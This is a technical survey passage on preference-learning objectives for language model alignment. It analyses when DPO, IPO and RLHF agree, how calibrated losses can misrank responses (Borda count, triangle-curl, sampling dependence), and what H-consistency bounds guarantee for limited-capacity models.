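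Asadi and colleagues connect this with the common observation that DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair. The lemma explains this only weakly, because it describes the optimum of the modified objective. The DPO loss itself doesn't change if both probabilities rise or fall by the same factor, so something else, such as the way the network shares weights between responses, must determine the direction. The argument does establish that two objectives with different solutions lead to the same loss, and a developer who minimises that loss can't tell from doing so which objective has been solved.

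In practice the network seems to provide some of the missing regularization. Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset with several values of $\beta$, then sampled 32 responses per test prompt from each model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference. Larger values of $\beta$ gave smaller divergences, although the loss does not penalize responses outside the data. They suggest that DPO does little to push probability towards responses very unlike those in the dataset.

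### A policy class that is too small

The equivalence with RLHF also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy. If it can't, the two methods give different approximations to it, because they weight errors differently. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of a squared penalty on log-ratio differences, averaged over pairs that the current policy generates. An offline loss has to average over the pairs in the dataset instead.

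For example, suppose the model in the three-response example must give b and c equal probability. In RLHF with the true reward, b and c then act as one option with the average of their rewards, and the best policy produces a 74% of the time. In the preference data, a wins 2/3 of its comparisons with b and 16/17 of its comparisons with c. Minimizing the logistic loss fits one margin to both, so the predicted win probability is the average of the two, about 80%. Even with unlimited data, the resulting policy produces a only 67% of the time.

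Tang and colleagues also construct an example in which gradient descent on the dataset's squared penalty can fail to bring the policy back to the reference. The reference is a mixture of three Gaussians, and the policy's only trainable parameter shifts that mixture left or right. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero at a shift of zero, but the squared penalty has other local minima far from there, where gradient descent could get stuck. Near the reference the two penalties move together, so this is less of a concern for training that starts there and stays close.

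### A reference policy with the wrong order

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The RLHF-optimal policy must therefore be more likely to produce the preferred response than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ by 2 to 1, the reference policy's odds of producing $y$ rather than $y'$ are 1 to 10, and $\beta = 1$. The RLHF-optimal odds are then 1 to 5, so the optimal policy still favours $y'$, which most annotators reject.

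However, DPO has the same optimum. The expected logistic loss on this pair is lowest at $u = \log 2$, which doubles the reference odds and also gives 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues' formulas for the RLHF optimum and the preference probability imply that the two optima match whether or not their condition holds. The condition determines only whether the shared optimum ranks the two responses as annotators do.

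Their concern about training is better founded, because correcting a badly biased reference gets slower as training proceeds. The size of DPO's gradient on a labelled pair is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$. In this example, as training brings the odds from 1:10 to even, $u$ rises from $0$ to $\log 10$ and the factor drops from $1/2$ to $1/11$.

IPO has a similar limit, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out. On a single labelled pair, its loss is zero when the policy's log-odds exceed the reference policy's by $1/(2\tau)$. If the reference policy gives the preferred response odds of 1 to 10, this increase must be more than about 2.3 to reverse the ranking. Yang and colleagues add constraints to the RLHF objective so that the policy itself ranks responses correctly. A developer may well want this, but the target is then no longer the KL-regularized optimal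 policy.

### How close does a small excess loss bring the policy?

All of the results so far describe exact minimisers. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, bound how far a policy can be from the ideal one when its loss is only close to the minimum. They assume that the loss is proper composite, which excludes hinge, and that some policy $\pi^*$ in the model's class gives every pair its best margin. With the logistic loss, Bradley-Terry preferences and the usual reference policy, $\pi^*$ is the KL-regularized optimal policy. If the excess loss is at most $\epsilon$, they prove that

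$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{\kappa}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{\kappa}.$$

The constant $C$ measures coverage. It is small if the dataset contains the responses that $\pi^*$ tends to produce. A value of $C$ is large enough if $\pi^*$ is never more than $C$ times as likely as the data distribution to produce a response. In the three-response example with uniform data, $C = 0.64 \times 3 = 1.92$. The constant $R$ limits the size of the log-ratio differences before they are multiplied by $\beta$.

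The choice of loss enters the theorem through the curvature $\kappa$. Where the loss is flat, a large error in the margin barely raises the average loss, so the policy can be far from optimal even when the excess loss is small. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss, $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to about 0.0007 at 7.3. The theorem therefore seems to favour IPO, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend losses with more curvature.

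The squared loss requires a less realistic assumption in return, as they acknowledge. In the three-response example, no policy gives every pair its best squared-loss margin, so the $\pi^*$ in the bound does not exist. When such a policy exists, it is optimal for a reward linear in the preference probability.

They tested the predictions on a summarization task with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, combining the logistic and squared losses with margins that either did or didn't use the reference policy. At regular intervals, a Gemini model compared the summaries with those of the initial policy. Quality at first improved at a similar rate with both losses. With the logistic loss it peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell in all the runs, but far more steeply with the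 logistic loss. With the squared loss, using the reference policy in the margin gave consistently better results.

At the end of training with the reference policy, the average log-ratio difference was about 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss, and the curvatures were about 0.00066 and 2, respectively. With these values and $C = 1$, the last term of the bound falls to 1 when the excess squared loss is about 0.04, but the excess logistic loss would have to be about $2\times10^{-35}$. The bound is therefore useless as a guarantee for that DPO run. This is consistent with the collapse, but it doesn't prove that the policy must get worse.

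The comparison also used different values of $\beta$, 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss. By Tang and colleagues' expansion, the squared loss therefore regularized about ten times as strongly near the reference policy. If both losses had used $\beta = 0.1$, it would have regularized only about twice as strongly. The mismatch in $\beta$ probably doesn't account for the whole difference in results, because Agarwal and colleagues saw no significant change in the squared loss's results between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$.

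## Does calibration survive when each response has only one score?

The calibration theorem lets a model choose the margin on every pair separately, whereas reward models and DPO give each response one score $s$ and subtract. For any three responses,

$$[s(a)-s(b)] + [s(b)-s(c)] + [s(c)-s(a)] = 0,$$

so any two of the margins determine the third. Scores therefore can't match majorities that form a cycle. When the majorities do form an order, some scores match every one of them, and it would be natural to expect a calibrated loss to find such scores. It often doesn't, even with unlimited labels and a model that can give each response any score.

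### A counterexample with three responses

Suppose annotators compare three pairs of responses equally often. They prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 95% of the time. All three majorities agree with the order a, b, c. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce that order, with a ranking error of 28.3%, the lowest possible even for a model with unrestricted margins. The table gives the scores that minimise each loss, with c's score set to zero.

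| Loss | Score of a | Score of b | b minus a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.13 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Savage | 1.18 | 1.26 | 0.08 |
| Exponential | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Squared, truncated squared | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the six losses rank b above a, which raises the ranking error to 35%. The sixth, the hinge loss, gives them equal scores. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, DPO's policy would produce b 49% of the time and a 39% of the time.

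The squared loss is the easiest to check. Its best free margins are $2\eta-1$, or 0.2 for a over b, 0.2 for a over c and 0.9 for b over c. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero, and choosing scores that sum to zero, gives each response one third of its total margin against the other two:

$$s(a) = \frac{0.2+0.2}{3} = 0.13, \qquad s(b) = \frac{-0.2+0.9}{3} = 0.23, \qquad s(c) = \frac{-0.2-0.9}{3} = -0.37.$$

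Response b loses narrowly to a but beats c by so much that its total is higher than a's. The truncated squared loss has the same minimiser because all three fitted margins are between $-1$ and 1.

For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the score of response $i$ is zero when

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j) = \sum_{j\neq i}\eta_{ij},$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. The fitted model must therefore predict the right total number of wins for each response. These totals are $0.6+0.6 = 1.2$ for a, $0.4+0.95 = 1.35$ for b and $0.4+0.05 = 0.45$ for c. The scores in the table meet the condition. They imply that a beats b 44% of the time and c 76% of the time, which adds up to 1.2, although both probabilities are wrong.

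The minimiser scores both a and b exactly 1 above c, where the hinge loss has its kink. Raising a's score by a small amount $t$ would lower the expected loss on the comparison with b by $0.2t$ but raise it on the comparison with c by $0.4t$, because that margin is already 1. Lowering a's score would increase the expected loss on both comparisons, so a and b stay tied.

These results are consistent with the second section's bounds on ranking error, which measure excess risk against the best unrestricted margins. In this example, the excess logistic risk is at least about 0.069 for any choice of scores. At that value, the bound allows up to 37 percentage points of lost accuracy, and the actual loss is 6.7 points. The wrong order lowers the average logistic loss by only 0.003 compared with forcing a and b to tie.

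### The Borda count

The condition on total wins is enough to predict the logistic order without solving for the scores. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted probability of beating every opponent, so its predicted total is higher. Since predicted and actual totals are equal at the minimum, the scores must rank responses by their actual totals. The squared loss gives the same ranking because its scores are linear in the totals. Ranking by total wins is called the Borda count in voting theory. Both losses recover this ranking for any preferences, as long as all pairs are compared equally often.

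The exponential loss doesn't follow the rule exactly. If b beats c only 80% of the time, a and b both have totals of 1.2, and the logistic and squared losses give them equal scores. The exponential loss still scores b about 0.01 higher because it penalizes errors on lopsided pairs more heavily.

The 60/60/95 pattern can arise even when every annotator ranks the responses consistently. Suppose 60% of annotators rank them a, b, c, another 35% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 5% rank them c, b, a. These rankings give exactly the three preference probabilities above. Response a is divisive, since 60% of annotators rank it first and the rest rank it last, while nobody ranks b last.

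It is therefore debatable whether putting b first is a mistake. Response a is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Someone who wants to avoid responses that a large minority dislikes might still choose b. But if the loss is meant to minimise ranking error, the Borda order is wrong, and a developer who relies on calibration would not expect it.

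### Measuring the misfit with triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues quantify how far preferences are from fitting any set of scores. They take the log-odds of a preference, $f^*(y,y') = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and add them up around a triangle of responses to the same prompt:

$$\operatorname{curl} f^*(y_1,y_2,y_3) = f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

The triangle-curl $\mathcal I(f^*)$ is the mean square of this sum over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons.

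The triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, apart from cases with probability zero. If the log-odds $f^*$ are differences of rewards, they sum to zero around any triangle. Conversely, suppose they sum to zero around every triangle. Fix any response $y_0$ and define $s(y) = f^*(y,y_0)$. The triangle formed by $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ then gives $f^*(y,y') = s(y)-s(y')$, so the log-odds are differences of scores, as Bradley-Terry requires.

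In the counterexample, the log-odds are 0.41 for a over b, 2.94 for b over c and $-0.41$ for c over a. The first and last cancel, leaving a curl of 2.94. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two preferences imply that annotators prefer a to c about 97% of the time, but in the counterexample they do so only 60% of the time.

The triangle-curl also limits how well a score-difference model can do on the logistic loss. Let $s^*(y)$ be the average log-odds of $y$ against a random response, and write $\Delta_s$ for the margins that scores $s$ produce. For any class of scores $\mathcal S$, Wills and colleagues show that

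$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \text{excess logistic risk} \;\le\; \frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac1{24}\,\mathcal I(f^*).$$

The first term depends on how closely the model can represent $s^*$, and it is zero if the model can represent $s^*$ exactly. The second term depends only on the preferences. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most $1/4$, so an error of $e$ in a margin adds at most $e^2/8$ to the expected loss. Among all scores, $s^*$ gives margins with the smallest mean squared distance from the log-odds, and that distance is $\mathcal I(f^*)/3$. Multiplying it by $1/8$ gives the second term, $\mathcal I(f^*)/24$.

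The upper bound assumes that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution and that the log-odds have a finite mean square, which rules out unanimous preferences. The lower bound also requires the true preference probabilities and every prediction the model can make to lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The excess logistic risk is then at least $\delta^2\,\mathcal I(f^*)/6$. Without such a limit, the curvature could be arbitrarily close to zero, and a large error in a margin might add almost nothing to the risk.

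To apply the bounds to the counterexample, suppose each response in a comparison is a uniform draw from a, b and c. Three draws are all different with probability $2/9$, and otherwise the curl is zero, so $\mathcal I(f^*) = \tfrac29\times 2.94^2 \approx 1.93$. The upper bound is then 0.080. The actual minimum is 0.046, lower than the 0.069 above because a third of the comparisons now pair a response with itself. With $\delta$ just below 0.05, the lower bound is only 0.0008. Much of that gap arises because the proof replaces $\delta(1-\delta)$ with the smaller $\delta^2$. Keeping the original expression raises the lower bound to 0.015.

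A positive lower bound means that no increase in model size can remove the excess risk, but the model may still rank responses correctly. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C by 70% but A to C by only 75%, the curl is 0.60, yet ranking by total wins still gives the right order. A cycle in which each response beats the next by 60% has a curl of 1.22, less than half that of the counterexample, but no set of scores can match its majorities. Triangle-curl measures errors in probabilities, so a developer who cares only about order can't use it to tell how wrong the ranking is.

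Developers can't easily measure it either, because estimating it requires preference probabilities for all three pairs in a triangle, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt. Wills and colleagues leave building an estimator to future work.

### What ranking theory already knew

Statisticians encountered this problem years before DPO, when they trained search engines and other ranking systems on pairwise losses. Duchi and colleagues found that the logistic, exponential and hinge losses were all inconsistent. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, later found that the logistic and exponential losses are consistent and the hinge loss is not. These findings appear to conflict because the two analyses define consistency with respect to different targets.

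Gao and Zhou study AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Each example has its own probability $p$ of being positive. If exactly one of two examples is positive, the odds that it is the first are

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{p'/(1-p')}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the log-odds of $p$ as the reward. The curl is therefore always zero in AUC problems, so a pattern such as 60/60/95 can't occur.

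Even so, calibration is not sufficient. The hinge loss is calibrated but can't reach its best margin on every pair, and Gao and Zhou prove that it is inconsistent with AUC. The same problem arises with preferences. Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry and prefer a to b 55% of the time and b to c 70% of the time, which implies that they prefer a to c 74% of the time. If they compare the pairs equally often, the hinge loss gives a, b and c scores of 1, 1 and 0, so a and b tie. Raising a's score by $t$ would reduce the loss on the comparison with b by $0.10t$ but increase it on the comparison with c by $0.26t$. The hinge loss ranked the responses correctly in the previous section's example only because the preference for a over b was stronger there, relative to how often c beat a.

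Gao and Zhou also show that a convex loss is consistent with AUC if it is differentiable everywhere, never increases, and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and truncated squared losses all meet this condition. Under the truncated squared loss, as under the hinge loss, the scores can't give every pair its best margin. The truncated squared loss is still consistent, so missing those margins doesn't explain why the hinge loss fails.

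A similar condition works for preferences. Suppose a beats every opponent more often than b does, but the minimiser scores a no higher than b. The gradient from each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. Against any given opponent, a's margin is no larger than b's, so by convexity the loss is at least as steep there, and each win raises a's score at least as strongly as a win raises b's. By the same reasoning, each defeat lowers a's score no more strongly. Since a also wins more often, the net gradient on a must be more favourable than the one on b. But both net gradients are zero at the minimum, which is a contradiction. The argument fails for the hinge loss because its slope jumps at a margin of 1, so there is no single gradient there to set to zero.

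The argument requires two things: the comparisons are between independent draws from one distribution, and a response higher in the majority order beats every opponent more often than a lower one does. The second condition is weaker than Bradley-Terry. The counterexample violates it because a ranks above b, but b beats c far more often than a does.

Some nonconvex losses are AUC consistent. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) considers losses for which $\varphi(u)+\varphi(-u)$ is constant, such as the sigmoid loss. It shows that calibration is not enough for AUC consistency in this family either, but that a loss in the family is consistent if it never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The sigmoid loss recovers the majority order even in the 60/60/95 example. Its expected loss on each pair approaches its lowest value as the margin goes to infinity in the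 majority's direction, and scores of $2t$, $t$ and 0 make all three margins grow together as $t$ increases. The same reasoning applies to any majority order that exists, whatever the sizes of the majorities. However, the gradients vanish as the margins grow, and the resulting policy puts all its probability on a.

### Pairwise disagreement is a harder target

*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) allows arbitrary preferences among the items. Each observation is a graph in which a weighted arrow from one item to another records a preference, and the aim is to minimise the total weight of the arrows that a ranking contradicts. When each graph contains a single comparison, this total is the ranking error under score differences, except in how ties are treated.

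Finding the best ranking for this target is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Since convex losses can generally be minimised efficiently, no convex loss can always lead to the best ranking unless P = NP.

That argument leaves open whether convex losses work when the best ranking is easy to find. Duchi and colleagues study this case under a low-noise condition. The net weight for a over b is the weight of preferences for a over b minus the weight for b over a. Whenever a beats b and b beats c, the net weight for a over c must be at least the net weight for a over b plus that for b over c. Under this condition the majorities can't form a cycle, and the best ranking is obvious. They prove that for any convex $\varphi$, the usual sum of pairwise losses still fails on some low-noise distribution. The theorem strengthens a result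 from their 2010 conference paper.

Unequal numbers of comparisons alone can make the logistic loss fail in this way. For example, with the preference probabilities still at 60/60/95, annotators might compare a with b 10 times, b with c 20 times and a with c 200 times. The net counts are then 2, 18 and 40, which satisfy the low-noise condition because 40 is more than $2+18$. The 200 comparisons keep a's score close to c's, while b's 95% record against c raises b's score. The logistic loss therefore puts b above a by 0.89, four times as far as with equal numbers of comparisons.

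Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, prove that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for pairwise disagreement, whether or not it is a sum over pairs. Their proof doesn't depend on whether P = NP. They prove the same for average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two measures of search quality.

Their example for pairwise disagreement has three items. A minority of annotators, say a quarter, report the full ranking a, b, c, and the rest report only that they prefer c to a. Two rankings contradict the fewest preferences: b, c, a and c, a, b. If a convex loss were calibrated, its near-optimal scores would have to produce both rankings and no others. But the near-optimal scores of a convex loss form a convex set, which contains every weighted average of two of its members. Some weighted average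 of scores that rank b above c and scores that rank c above b must therefore tie b and c. The two ways of breaking that tie give rankings that differ only in the order of b and c, and at least one of them is not optimal.

This proof relies on preferences whose majorities form a cycle, so it doesn't imply failure on a dataset with a clear majority order. The counterexample at the start of this section shows failure with such an order too, but only for particular losses.

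Usunier and Calauzènes show in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that if any convex loss is consistent for a ranking target, so is some form of regression. When no form of regression is consistent, any consistent loss must be non-convex, and for some data distributions it has local minima that are not optimal. Gradient descent could therefore get stuck, even though the global minimum gives the right order.

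Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, ask what must be true of preferences for a given algorithm to find an optimal ranking. Least squares and a method related to Google's PageRank both find one when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A version of the Borda count and maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, which minimises the logistic loss, succeed under a strictly weaker condition. They describe the maximum likelihood result as the more surprising, since the method works here even when its model is wrong. It is less surprising given the condition on total wins, which implies that maximum likelihood and the Borda count produce the same order when all pairs are compared equally often.

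Rajkumar and Agarwal also call their condition "low-noise", but it must differ from Duchi and colleagues' condition, under which the logistic loss can fail. It must also exclude the 60/60/95 example, where the Borda order is wrong. They propose an algorithm based on support vector machines that works under a still weaker condition.

Duchi and colleagues suggest first combining many annotators' partial preferences about the same query, for example by averaging them, and then fitting scores by applying the loss to the combined result. For some ranking targets, this gives a consistent convex procedure. It needs many judgments for each query, so it would have nothing to combine in a preference dataset with one labelled pair per prompt.

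### The order can depend on which pairs annotators see

With independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, the logistic loss ranks responses in the same order as IPO's squared loss, by their probability of beating a random draw from $\mu$. The Borda count is the special case where $\mu$ is uniform. In the counterexample, a draw of c favours b, by 95% to 60%, while draws of a or b favour a by 10 percentage points. Response a therefore comes out ahead only if

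$$0.10\,(\mu_a+\mu_b) > 0.35\,\mu_c,$$

which means that c must make up less than $2/9$ of the draws, or about 22%. With uniform sampling it makes up a third. If a developer switched to a better generator that rarely produced c, DPO and IPO would both reverse their order of a and b, although no annotator had changed their mind.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, with a uniform reference policy, no single sampling distribution $\mu$ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. It also proves that some $\mu$ works for each such set. The distributions in the proof favour responses that annotators like, which a good model might do anyway. But choosing such a $\mu$ requires knowing the preferences beforehand. The paper suggests estimating them from comparisons but does not develop a procedure.

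The paper proves that for some preferences with a clear majority order, IPO cannot recover the whole order under any $\mu$ that gives every response a positive probability. Here is an example with four responses, where each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| b | | 90% | 75% |
| c | | | 60% |

The majority order is a, b, c, d. Response a does 10 points better than b when the opponent is a or b, and 15 points worse when the opponent is c or d. So a ranks above b only if c and d together make up at most 40% of the opponents drawn. Likewise, c ranks above d only if a and b together make up at most 40%. Both conditions can't hold, because the four shares add up to 100%. If all four responses are drawn equally often, for instance, both pairs are reversed.

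These problems disappear if preferences are what the paper calls "strongly transitive", meaning that whenever a ranks above b and b above c, the preference for a over c is at least as strong as the preferences for a over b and for b over c. IPO then preserves the order for every $\mu$. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone preferences both meet this condition. IPO therefore preserves the order even when preferences violate Bradley-Terry, as long as they are strongly transitive.

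Dependence on $\mu$ also matters when developers train in rounds, using the latest model to generate new pairs. The paper proves that if each new IPO policy strongly influences the next round's sampling, the policies can oscillate when preferences are cyclic and can collapse onto a few responses when preferences are strongly transitive.

### Annotators with different rewards

Fitting one score per response to many people's comparisons amounts to running an election. Ge and colleagues treat RLHF this way in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They examine whether linear rewards learned with convex losses satisfy basic axioms from voting theory, such as unanimity, which says that if everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward should agree.

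A fitted linear reward can violate unanimity even when all annotators have the same linear reward. Suppose each response has two numerical features, and four responses have the values (0, 0), (0, 0.1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Every annotator's reward is the first feature plus a tenth of the second, and they always choose the response with the higher reward. Everyone therefore prefers the second response to the first. But fitting a linear reward to all six pairs with the squared loss gives weights of 0.68 and $-0.11$, which reverses that preference. The squared loss penalizes margins above 1, and a negative weight on the second feature reduces the excessive margin between the fourth response and the first. If each response had its own score, the squared loss would rank the responses by total wins, which gives the right order here.

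Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose every annotator follows Bradley-Terry, but with different rewards. For 70% of them, a is better than b by 1, so they choose a 73% of the time. For the other 30%, b is better by 10, so they almost always choose b. Overall, annotators choose a about 51% of the time, so any calibrated loss gives a the higher score on this pair. But b's average reward is 2.3 higher. No loss can correct this, because the same preference probability could come from a population in which almost everyone is nearly indifferent.

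Voting theorists call the resulting loss of average welfare "distortion". Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang apply the idea to language models in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which, according to Wills and colleagues, quantifies the loss from combining different people's Bradley-Terry models into a single policy or ranking. Distortion is a separate problem from triangle-curl. With only two responses, the curl is always zero, but the average reward can still be higher for the response that the scores rank second.

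### Scoring pairs instead of responses

An alternative to scoring each response separately is a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs a margin. The calibration results for free margins apply directly to this model, given enough data and capacity.

The first drawback of a pairwise model is that minimising the loss may no longer give the developer a policy directly. DPO does give one, because its margins are differences of log-ratios, and these differences always sum to zero around a triangle of responses. If a pairwise model's margins have nonzero curl, meaning that they don't sum to zero around some triangle, no policy has matching log-ratios, and the developer needs a second stage of training.

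Choosing the best of 32 drafts takes 32 evaluations if each draft gets its own score, but 496 if every pair is compared. If the pairwise results contain a cycle, there may be no best draft.

Nash learning from human feedback handles cycles by treating alignment as a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and the payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its response to the opponent's. The learned policy maximises its win probability against the worst-case opponent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* reports a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that, without regularization, such a policy produces only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. In the 60/60/95 example, that set contains only *a*, so the policy always produces *a*, even though 40% of annotators like it least. In a symmetric three-way cycle, the policy produces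 each response a third of the time.

A developer could instead turn the pairwise model back into a reward by averaging each response's win probability over a set of opponents. Standard KL-regularized training would then work, but the average is the same quantity that IPO uses. With a, b and c as equally likely opponents, b would again score higher than a.

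## What guarantee is left for a neural network of limited capacity?

In the previous section, each response could have any score. A network with finitely many weights has less freedom to set scores, because changing one weight changes many of them. Minimising a calibrated loss can therefore produce the wrong ranking, even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and labels are unlimited.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy produces them equally often. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces A, B and C in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. With $v = \beta\theta$, the implicit rewards are $v$, $-v$ and 0, up to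 a constant. They can rank the responses A, C, B or B, C, A, but never in the true order B, A, C.

Suppose annotators compare A with C three times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Of the two available rankings, (A, C, B) has a lower ranking error than (B, C, A), 48.4% against 51.6%. But the logistic loss is smallest at $v = -0.07$, which gives (B, C, A). With three free scores, minimising the same loss would have recovered the rewards exactly.

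Classification has the same problem. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, cite a 2013 result by Long and Servedio that minimising a consistent loss can leave a constant error in cases where an inconsistent loss brings the error close to zero.

### H-consistency bounds

Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of scoring functions that a model can represent. Write $R(h)$ for the ranking error of a function $h$ in this set, $R_\varphi(h)$ for its average loss, and $R^*(\mathcal H)$ and $R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H)$ for the lowest values in the set. An H-consistency bound has the form

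$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal H) + M(\mathcal H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h) - R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H) + M_\varphi(\mathcal H)\big).$$

It must hold for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ and every distribution of comparisons, with a single nondecreasing function $\Gamma$. The corrections $M$ and $M_\varphi$ are called minimizability gaps. For the loss, the gap is

$$M_\varphi(\mathcal H) = \inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[C(h)\big] - \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} C(h)\Big],$$

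where $C(h)$ is the conditional risk of $h$ on a pair. The first term uses one model for all pairs, while the second may use a different model from $\mathcal H$ for each pair. The gap is therefore the cost of making one model serve every pair. $M(\mathcal H)$ is the same difference for the ranking error.

In the one-parameter example, the best single model has an average logistic loss of 0.692. Choosing $v$ separately for each pair would lower it to 0.539, a gap of 0.153. With $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2t}$, the bound guarantees that the ranking error of the loss's minimiser is at most 31 percentage points above the best in the set, while the actual difference is 3.3 points.

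In this case, the H-consistency bound is the ordinary calibration bound rearranged, because $R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H)$ cancels and the model can give any single pair its ideal margin. The two bounds differ when $\mathcal H$ limits the margin on individual pairs. For example, suppose no margin can exceed 1 and the data contain only one pair, with $\eta = 0.99$. The best available logistic loss is 0.32, compared with 0.06 without the limit. The approximation error is therefore about 0.27, but the minimizability gap is zero because the model that minimises the loss on the only pair also minimises the expected loss. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) states that, in general, the minimizability gap for a surrogate loss is at most the approximation error and can be strictly smaller.

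Training can't reduce the gap, which depends only on the loss, the model set and the data distribution. According to *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), the gap is zero if $\mathcal H$ contains all functions, or if the best model in $\mathcal H$ is as good as the best of all functions. Mao and colleagues prove that $\Gamma$ grows like a square root near zero for a broad class of smooth convex losses, so they treat the gaps as the main difference between these losses. A developer would struggle to choose a loss by comparing gaps, because calculating them requires the true preference probabilities.

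### A bound that has to cover every distribution

Mohri and Zhong apply this framework to preference learning and reach a negative result. They make two main assumptions about $\mathcal H$:

- **Regularity:** for any pair of responses, some model in $\mathcal H$ ranks them in either given order.
- **Equicontinuity:** for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a prompt with two distinct responses on which every model in $\mathcal H$ has a margin smaller than $\varepsilon$ in size.

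The second assumption is intended for near-synonyms. If limits on the weights stop scores from changing quickly, every model gives two almost identical responses almost identical scores.

The theorem also assumes that $\mathcal H$ contains the function that scores everything zero. Under its assumptions, any $\Gamma$ continuous at zero must satisfy $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for all $t$. Since a ranking error can't exceed 1, such a bound is vacuous.

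For the proof, take a small $\varepsilon$ and a pair on which every model's margin is below $\varepsilon$. Let the data consist of this pair alone, with unanimous annotators. Both minimizability gaps are then zero. By regularity, some model ranks the pair correctly, so $R^*(\mathcal H) = 0$. The zero function gives a tie, which the paper's convention counts as an error here, so its ranking error is 1. Its logistic loss is $\log 2$, and every model's loss is at least $\log(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is only about $\varepsilon/2$ less than $\log 2$. The bound therefore requires $\Gamma(\varepsilon/2) \ge 1$ for every small $\varepsilon$, so $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$ by continuity at zero.

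For preferences, the argument doesn't depend on how ties are counted. By regularity, some model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and by equicontinuity its margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Its logistic loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and its ranking is an error under any convention for ties. In an earlier version of the result, *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) also considers a setting where a tie counts as half an error, and there it proves only $\Gamma(t) \ge 1/2$.

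### What the theorem leaves open

The pair used in the proof depends on $\varepsilon$, so each proposed bound fails on a different distribution. Training may still work on a fixed distribution. Suppose annotators are unanimous on a single pair and some model gives it a margin of 0.5. Any model whose logistic loss is within 0.21 of the best must then have a positive margin, so driving the excess loss to zero also removes the ranking error. The theorem rules out a single guarantee that covers all distributions, which is a much weaker result than showing that DPO fails on a particular dataset.

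Mohri and Zhong state in their abstract that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is true of the excess loss but false of the loss itself. Every misranked label has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2$, so

$$R(h) \le \frac{R_\varphi(h)}{\log 2}.$$

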